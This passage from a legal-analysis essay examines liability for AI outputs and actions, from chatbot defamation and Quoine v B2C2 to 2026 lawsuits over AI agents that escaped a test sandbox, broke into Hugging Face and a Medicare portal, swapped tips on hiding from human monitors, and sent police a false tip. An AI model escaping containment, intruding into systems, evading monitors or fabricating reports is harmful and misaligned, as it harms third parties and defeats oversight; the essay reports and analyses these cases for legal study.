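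In Delaware, a claim survives this stage if it could possibly succeed. Judge Adams had not seen the letters, so she decided only that they might show knowledge. The case can now go to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Much will depend on the contents of the letters. Four times in August, Google's AI allegedly generated the claim that Starbuck took part in the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. If his letters had denied this and the right people read them, Google would have had good reason to doubt the claim each time its AI repeated it. But no letter could have warned Google that in October its AI would generate a false story about Starbuck shooting a man in the leg. For that statement, he would have to argue that Google was reckless to leave the system running when it kept generating false claims that the same man had committed crimes. This argument is stronger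 than Walters's because it concerns a known problem with a named person rather than the general unreliability of chatbots. Whether it amounts to actual malice is still undecided.

Google also said that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Judge Adams did not require this so early in the case, but it is a fair question, because nobody can reliably delete one falsehood from a trained model the way an editor can delete a false article. A company can, however, filter the model's replies after a complaint. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements. This remedy is crude, since it also blocks true statements and affects other people called Brian Hood.

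If a complaint counts as knowledge, a politician could complain about a true story, and a company that feared a lawsuit might block the story without investigating. Companies might also choose not to read complaints, although American courts can infer actual malice if a publisher deliberately avoids learning the truth.

Starbuck also relies on the AI's own output. He says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Judge Adams declined to disregard this before discovery, since the AI might be able to "review and understand its own programming". This is probably the weakest part of his case, because a chatbot that produces false reports of convictions can also produce a false confession, and Google's records should be a far better guide to how many users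 saw what. Even a true confession would matter only as evidence of what people at Google had intended.

### Quoine v. B2C2

Contract law has produced the most careful answer so far to the question of whose mind counts. On 19 April 2017, a trading program belonging to a company called B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate they were worth about 12. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains how this happened:

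1. Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program. That program could no longer see outside prices, and the exchange gradually ran short of orders.
2. B2C2's program needed other traders' orders to calculate a price. Its author, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could continue without them. The market rate was about 0.04.
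3. The shortage of orders made two traders who had borrowed ether appear unable to repay it. Quoine's system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of the traders' mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence generally requires that the other party knew of the mistake, or that it ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

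The court examined Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It found that neither was true, since he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Four of the five judges therefore upheld B2C2's contract claim. They also thought the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, which further weakened Quoine's defence.

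Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought it unrealistic to judge the trades by what a programmer had foreseen long before. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently realised this, because the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered the email irrelevant because he sent it after the trades. Mance would have let Quoine cancel them, since doing so would have harmed no outsider.

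### When nobody wrote the price

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge, at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and said they "have no mind of their own". He left open how the law would treat an AI that might be said to have one.

Boonen's knowledge was useful to the court because he had chosen the price himself and could explain why. Whether a program is deterministic is not quite the right test for that kind of knowledge. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a deterministic program as one whose every step goes back to a programmer's decision, and contrasts it with machine learning. But a neural network can also give the same output every time if its developer turns off the randomness,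 even though nobody wrote its rules.

Suppose instead that B2C2 had trained its software by rewarding profit. In training, an absurd price is occasionally accepted when the exchange is nearly empty, and one such sale earns more than a month of ordinary trading, so the software learns to offer absurd prices at those moments. Nobody at B2C2 chose the price or thought about other people's mistakes, so B2C2 would probably keep the money under the majority's test. If Boonen had written the same strategy on purpose, B2C2 would probably lose the money. The company therefore does better if its software learns to exploit mistakes than if a programmer writes it to do so.

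SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also questions whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for learned systems. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) says the test would be much harder to apply to a team of programmers than to one programmer.

A court can close part of the gap by counting what people learn later. The Singapore majority said that it counts as knowledge if someone running a program discovers that it profits from mistakes and leaves it running for that reason. The majority also treated wilful blindness as knowledge. A trading firm that sees a month's profit arrive in one night and asks no questions might still keep that money, but it would be in a weak position if the same thing happened again.

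Mance's test would also cover the first night because, like Ayres and Balkin's objective standards, it doesn't depend on how the software came to offer the price. The drawback is that traders want to know a completed sale will stand, and the test makes that less certain. Mance would have limited the remedy to fundamental errors that any reasonable trader would recognise at once, and that uncertainty seems tolerable when the price is 250 times the market rate.

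### Air Canada's chatbot

Some claims avoid the problem because they do not require knowledge. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. According to another page on the site, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

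Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

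Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required a false statement, a lack of reasonable care, and a customer who reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The claim could succeed even if nobody at Air Canada knew that the chatbot was wrong. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. Unlike Riehl, who had reasons to distrust ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit, a passenger has little reason to distrust an airline about its own fares.

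The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a learned system. The reasoning would be the same either way, but it would change if the law made the software a legal person. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July Delaware officials proposed giving corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A company that dealt with its customers through such a firm might be able to revive Air Canada's argument.

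In 2026 a Munich court went further than the Canadian tribunal by acting against false statements about third parties. It ordered Google to stop its AI search summaries from linking companies to an alleged fraud scheme. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the summary was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. Google had produced a similar answer even after the companies sent it a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. But under German law, a claimant who only wants a false statement stopped does not generally have to prove fault, so the court did not need to establish that anyone at Google had read the warning. Google said it would appeal.

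An order like this suits learned systems well because it addresses future false answers without anyone having to explain why the system produced earlier ones. It does not compensate a company like Wolf River for contracts it has already lost.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred a version of Air Canada's defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". If the delivery robot had injured the pedestrian in California, neither its developer nor the courier company could have made that argument.

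The statute still leaves defendants free to dispute causation and foreseeability, to argue that someone else was partly at fault, and to raise any other defence. The developer couldn't tell a jury that the robot chose the shortcut by itself, but it could say that no reasonable developer would have expected the shortcut. Those two arguments are hard to tell apart in practice, so judges will have to decide how close a lawyer may come to the forbidden one. No published decision appears to have applied the statute yet. The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco may produce one, although the earliest of them concern conversations from before the statute took effect.

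AB 316 also does not relieve a claimant of the burden of proving what somebody knew. In a case like *Walters*, the company can defend itself without blaming its AI, by pointing out that the claimant has not shown that anyone at the company knew the statement was false.

California could not abolish the requirement either, because the Supreme Court held in 1974 that the First Amendment forbids states to impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. A state could perhaps help private claimants by treating a company as negligent if it receives a specific complaint about a false output and does nothing within a set time. Starbuck would still have to prove what somebody at Google knew or suspected, because he is a public figure.

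## AI agents that attacked third parties without being told to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally get into someone else's computer, and perhaps no person intended this break-in.

### How many agents, and for how long

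*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm alert, describes a test OpenAI ran to find out how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, in an environment cut off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the agents found a flaw in that software and got out, and two days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

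Accounts of the attack give different numbers of agents, mostly because they count different things. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident and found that more than 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board and about 700 carried out the attack. California's lawsuit refers to hundreds, which fits the smaller figure. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* gives a figure of about 1,000, which fits neither and is probably a loose estimate. Each agent was a separate running copy of a model, so 700 agents does not mean 700 different systems.

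Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Cohen and colleagues report about 17,000 actions in under two days, while California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. They may be using different start or end times. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, the attack had already ended by then on either estimate.

### A health portal, a wiki and a false tip

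An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The wiki was public, so someone at OpenAI could have read the edits, but that doesn't show that anyone did.

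After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. It announced in late July that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The tip concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to an ABC News report cited in one of the lawsuits that followed, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Sending a tip doesn't require breaking into anything, so a law against hacking would not cover this incident even if somebody had intended it.

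There is no agreed count of such incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving. Companies thought these events worth checking, but many may turn out to be harmless.

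### The lawsuits

State officials were the first to act. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states told OpenAI that it had failed to check that its test environment was isolated. They demanded that it stop such tests until it could show it could control them, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama is investigating under its deceptive trade practices law. MLex (2026) reports that some observers doubt whether consumer protection laws fit internal tests of models that were not for sale.

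Three lawsuits followed in California.

| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI | Public Citizen and others v. five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Plaintiff | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | The state, through its attorney general, Rob Bonta | Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups |
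| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal basis | Unfair competition and the state's hacking law | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition |
| Aim | An injunction (a court order to stop) | An injunction, an order to remove the danger, and civil penalties | An injunction |

No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026, so the plaintiffs' statements about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of the three cases.

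In its complaint, as quoted by Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". California's hacking law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST doesn't own the hacked systems. The state's unfair competition law, however, treats a business practice as unlawful if it breaks another law, and lets private plaintiffs sue if they lost money or property because of it. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to deal with the incident. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, as long as the costs went beyond those of suing.

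The nonprofit LASST is suing OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST relies on California's AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it still has to prove that somebody knew about the break-in, because the state's hacking law requires knowledge.

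The order LASST wants has the same weakness. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. If more agents escaped, OpenAI could say that it had not knowingly caused the access and so had not violated the order. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair business practices. An order that described specific practices, such as testing agents' hacking skills with an open internet connection, would be much more useful.

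### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

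OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented". It could be both unprecedented and foreseeable, because a company that asks a capable model to hack, with reduced safeguards, should expect the model to try targets it was not given, even if no model has done so before. The Medicare breach a month earlier would strengthen the case that OpenAI was careless, but only if OpenAI knew about the breach by the time of the attack or should have known. The government heard nothing about the breach until September, which could mean that OpenAI found out late or that it kept quiet.

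The criticism of the test environment has some support. Representative Greg Casar, who had asked OpenAI about the incidents, wrote that its answer of 31 August revealed "improper sandboxing" and other security errors by OpenAI and its software supplier. This is a politician's reading of the company's letter. The logs would be better evidence, but Casar complained that OpenAI had not released them.

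California does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack to win its public nuisance claim. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to, such as a clear road. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. Under that approach, the state would have to show that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, but not that it knew what the agents were doing on 11 July.

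The comparison isn't perfect, because the paint companies were promoting a product and OpenAI was running an experiment. Courts have also worried that nuisance law could displace every other kind of claim. Oklahoma's supreme court gave that as a reason when it rejected an opioid nuisance case in 2021.

Civil penalties under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it counted each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, the maximum would be $42.5 million. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than either penalty.

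The allegations of deception, like the charge against Cruise over its crash report, concern people's statements, not the software's actions. California also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

### Suing five developers at once

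Public Citizen and its allies go further in their suit, asking a court to act against the leading American developers together. They allege that the developers know their systems do not reliably do what they were intended to do, and that the developers have no dependable way to control them. Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

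Such general knowledge did not help Mark Walters, because defamation law required knowledge of the specific false statement. It could count for more in an unfair competition case, where the practice itself is in dispute. But a warning about future catastrophe is weak evidence that a particular company tests its models carelessly today. The attacks described at the start of the complaint all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX have a stronger argument that they should not be in the case. A court may also hesitate to set safety rules for an entire industry under a statute about unfair business practices.

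Developers that disclosed their incidents are the easiest to sue. Anthropic found the three break-ins by looking for them, and two of the victims would not otherwise have known they had been attacked. If only the companies that disclose incidents are sued, companies have a financial reason not to look for them.

### Nobody who meant to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act's provisions on fraud and deliberate damage also require somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly.

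Suppose an engineer starts a test in which agents must steal a file from a dummy company. The agents decide that a real company probably has the answer, and they break in there. The engineer intended an attack only on the dummy, so a court could not attribute to the employer any intention to break into the real company. The agents might have intended the break-in under a criterion like Ward and colleagues', but the Act applies to people and organisations, not to software.

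*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack someone, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, the outcome depends on how foreseeable the break-in was. A crime is hardest to prove if the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. The July test falls somewhere between the last two, because the assignment was to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

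In July 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case about autonomous hacking by AI, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone at OpenAI since. An executive order of 2 June directed the US attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it cannot change what the Act requires prosecutors to prove.

### Recklessness

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could rely on a part of the Act that mentions recklessness. In their view, a company may be consciously disregarding a known risk if it disables safeguards, tells a highly capable model to exploit weaknesses, and leaves it a restricted route to the internet.

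That might well be reckless, but the Act applies recklessness only to the damage. It punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". The engineer in the example was reckless about whether the agents would access a real company's computer. The Act has no offence of reckless access, so this route to liability seems weaker than Cohen and colleagues suggest.

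Both cited precedents are limited as models for OpenAI's case because the defendants meant their software to reach other people's property. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers and did much more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not intended the damage. His case would be a better model for OpenAI's if the program had been meant for a single laboratory machine and had escaped. In the other case, a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company had deliberately sent to the car and that allegedly caused damage.

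### What the company knew

American federal law makes it easier to convict a company than English law did after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank. A company can be guilty of a crime committed by even a junior employee, if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but an employee must still have committed the crime.

Prosecutors have sometimes overcome this by adding together what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. In a case like OpenAI's, one employee might know about the link to the outside, another that the models look for ways around obstacles, and a third that the network traffic looks odd. Together, these facts might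 amount to knowledge that agents were probably escaping.

Another federal appeals court rejected this method in a civil fraud case in 2010. Even courts that accept it have used it to combine pieces of knowledge, which is much easier than combining three people's innocent plans into an intention to break in.

A separate federal rule treats someone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. It applies, for example, to a person who tricks a courier into carrying drugs. It would also apply to a developer who used agents to commit a crime without getting caught, but not to one who didn't expect its agents to act that way.

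### Wilful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. The Supreme Court required more than recklessness for this in *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Poor monitoring, however bad, does not make a company wilfully blind, but a manager who heard that agents had got out and told staff not to open the logs would be. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and only ignoring them could count as wilful blindness. Only internal messages and testimony could show which happened. Even proof of wilful blindness would establish only knowledge, and prosecutors using the Act's main offence would still have to persuade a court that the access was intentional.

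Prosecutors have an easier argument each time an incident recurs. In its analysis of the hardest case, Alston & Bird assumes that nothing similar has happened before, and says that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the result. A developer that reran the July test with the same link in place would struggle to claim that the outcome was unexpected. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly about a trader who discovers that a program profits from mistakes and leaves it running.

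*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case under the same Act, shows how much a warning can matter. Perplexity's AI browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and alleges that Perplexity continued. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. After Amazon objected, it made little difference that no human at Perplexity directed each visit. Hugging Face had no chance to object in advance because nobody had told it about the agents.

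Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks considered, and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors could also use it, so it protects only a company whose precautions were reasonable.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. On 9 October, after the false police tip, the White House AI task force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

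Bessent's statement is more a sensible goal than a description of current law. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages that would charge developers for near misses, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The false tip is an example. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give the police false information, but there may have been no person who knew the tip was false. Even Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

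Weil's warning applies better to criminal law than to civil law, since victims can still sue a developer for negligence. But they may have trouble recovering the cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a position between Bessent's and Weil's at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He praised the flexibility of state tort law and said the Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard he described as written for human perpetrators.

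LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting people sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the Act, but only for a violation of it, so they have the same problem proving intent as prosecutors. The suggestion would therefore achieve little unless Congress also changed the state of mind the Act requires. Ohm also recommended strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident seriously injures or kills someone.

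The subcommittee's chair, Republican Josh Hawley, argued that agents are products and that when a recklessly made one does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." Other Republicans at the hearing mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says they have formally introduced it, while LaCasse describes only plans to do so. The bill has not become law.

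The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they were reckless about hacking by their agents. So would developers that knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the July test, and it plainly knew that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability. A court would only have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable.

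This would fill most of the gap, but "should have known" describes negligence, and Murphy says that executives could go to prison. Criminal law rarely imprisons people for negligence, and usually only when someone has died. Roll Call describes the developer's offence as reckless design, and prison would be easier to justify for recklessness. The choice between negligence and recklessness is probably the most important detail in the bill.

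The bill would also cause problems for developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. If a court expected safeguards that users couldn't remove, publishing a model with serious hacking skills might become a crime. Some people would welcome that, but Congress should decide openly whether to make it one.

### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

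An invented case shows how the proposals differ. An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's records, and the hospital spends $2 million repairing its systems. In the first version, the developer's engineers had watched agents escape the week before and reran the test unchanged. In the second, nobody had checked whether the test environment was isolated. In the third, outside experts had checked it and people were monitoring the test, but the agent used a flaw nobody knew about.

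| Is the developer liable? | Ignored an earlier escape | Never checked | Took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking law | Doubtful | No | No |
| Existing negligence law | Probably | Probably | No |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Yes | Yes, if negligence is enough | No |
| CLAIM Act draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trahan's draft makes a difference in the last column. The hospital did nothing wrong, had no say in the test and gained nothing from it, so there is a good case for making the developer pay the $2 million. The draft would also apply to harm from agents generally, whereas the Hawley-Murphy bill covers only hacking. Someone the police questioned because of an AI's false tip could perhaps sue under the CLAIM Act, but not under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

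The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). How much this adds to negligence law depends on whether developers could still avoid liability by proving they had taken care. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an escaped agent before a victim did. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

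A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require large online platforms to give access to AI agents that act for consumers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent with permission to use a platform does something its user never authorised. If it passed without a liability rule, agents would gain access to more systems while liability for such actions remained unsettled. The bill was pending in a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

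If Congress passes a new hacking offence, prosecutors will not be able to charge OpenAI under it for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. A new civil claim could apply to past events, as the one in the AI LEAD Act would.

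## Whether denying AI intentions helps hold developers accountable

People who want OpenAI to answer for the Hugging Face attack disagree about how to describe the agents that carried it out. Some argue that the agents are only software, so the attack was OpenAI's own doing. Others worry that if the agents intended nothing and no employee intended the break-in, OpenAI will escape liability under every law that requires intent.

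### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that an AI system "didn't mean to" cause a harm may be making any of three claims:

- The system has no conscious intentions.
- The system does not pursue goals.
- Nobody is at fault.

The claim about consciousness is probably true of the delivery robot and hard to settle for a large language model. The claim about goals is false of many AI agents, whether or not they are conscious. Alston & Bird point out that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious, because it may be using unauthorised methods to pursue the goal someone gave it.

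The claim about fault doesn't follow from either of the others. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compares the AI companies to someone who owns a tiger and puts no lock on the cage, though he isn't sure that AI models are quite so dangerous. The tiger's owner never wanted it to hurt anyone but is still responsible for the missing lock. A tiger has goals and is presumably conscious, but the owner of a badly maintained dam, which has neither goals nor consciousness, can be just as much at fault when it bursts.

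### The argument that denial helps

The case for denying that AI systems have intentions runs roughly like this:

1. A system without intentions cannot be responsible for what it does.
2. People designed, trained, released or used the system, and by doing so they exposed others to a risk.
3. Courts can judge those people by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever anybody intended.
4. So a company cannot escape liability by saying that its system intended nothing.

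The fullest version comes from two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They call the people behind an AI system the "real parties in interest" and describe three ways to hold them liable. A company can be liable for what its AI does on its behalf, much as an employer is for a worker. It can also be liable for training or supervising the AI badly, or for hosting an AI that a reasonable person would know might hurt somebody. They say that, in general, nobody should be able to reduce the care they owe by replacing a person with a machine. That principle would remove any advantage the courier company might gain under English law by replacing its cyclists with robots.

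Ayres and Balkin point out that courts often decide cases without knowing what anyone actually intended. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, as when they treat a person who knew that an injury was practically certain as having intended it. They may also ignore actual intentions and apply an objective standard. In contract cases, for example, they consider how a reasonable person would have understood the parties.

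Ayres and Balkin argue that when liability does depend on what someone actually thought, the main reason is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show the speaker had some awareness that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people unsure of what the law allows might not say things they are entitled to say. Software has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

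They apply this to several fields of law:

- **Contracts.** A company whose AI makes a contract cannot object that it didn't know what the AI was doing. A Connecticut statute already recognises contracts between two electronic agents even if no person knew about them.
- **Fiduciary work.** A company that uses AI for work involving special trust, such as managing a client's money, owes the client the highest standard of care, as a human adviser would.
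- **Defamation.** The developer of a chatbot resembles the maker of a defective product more than a careless reporter. It should choose training material carefully, filter and test the chatbot's output, and keep updating the system. A warning does not excuse a bad design.
- **Copyright.** Infringement doesn't require intent, but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin would let AI companies claim fair use only if they had taken reasonable precautions, such as filters that block long copied passages.
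- **Securities.** They cite a 2023 Senate bill that would drop the usual mental element when AI breaks securities law, unless the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Their defamation rule would not have helped Mark Walters, who had no evidence of carelessness and had suffered no loss. It would help Robby Starbuck more, because it would matter less who at Google had read his letters.

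However, the Constitution requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove actual malice, and Ayres and Balkin's reason for making an exception is incomplete. Although a chatbot can't be frightened into silence, a developer that faced a negligence claim over every false sentence about a politician might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all. Users would then lose accurate criticism along with the false claims. Ayres and Balkin consider the rights of people who want to read what a chatbot writes, but reply that the law doesn't usually protect a statement more strongly for its readers' sake than for its speaker's. That reply doesn't address the developer's fear of liability.

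The argument's larger weakness is that its conclusion hardly depends on its opening premise, that AI systems lack intentions. Employers are liable for employees, who plainly have intentions, so a company could be just as liable for an AI system that had them. The reasonable-person standard makes the company liable. Although Ayres and Balkin deny that AI programs actually have intentions, they also say that the law should, where necessary, presume that these programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

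### Machines as shields, and talk of "rogue" AI

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant are wary of treating machines as independent actors for a different reason. They think people would use a machine with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, which several governments set up and which borrowed heavily to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member governments and failed, because the debts belonged to the Council, a separate legal person. A court will sometimes hold a company's owners liable for what the company did, but with an independent machine it might find nobody in charge.

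This is a good argument against making AI systems legal persons, but it doesn't show that they have no goals. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, but a court in either state could still ask what an AI agent had been trying to do.

In its complaint against OpenAI, California treats talk of "rogue" AI as a way to hide ordinary carelessness. But the Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, so the complaint doesn't describe them as inert tools. OpenAI has objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

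### The argument that denial hinders

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. Some laws apply only if somebody had a particular intention.
2. When an AI agent chooses its own methods, perhaps no person had that intention.
3. The agent's own aims don't count as an intention.
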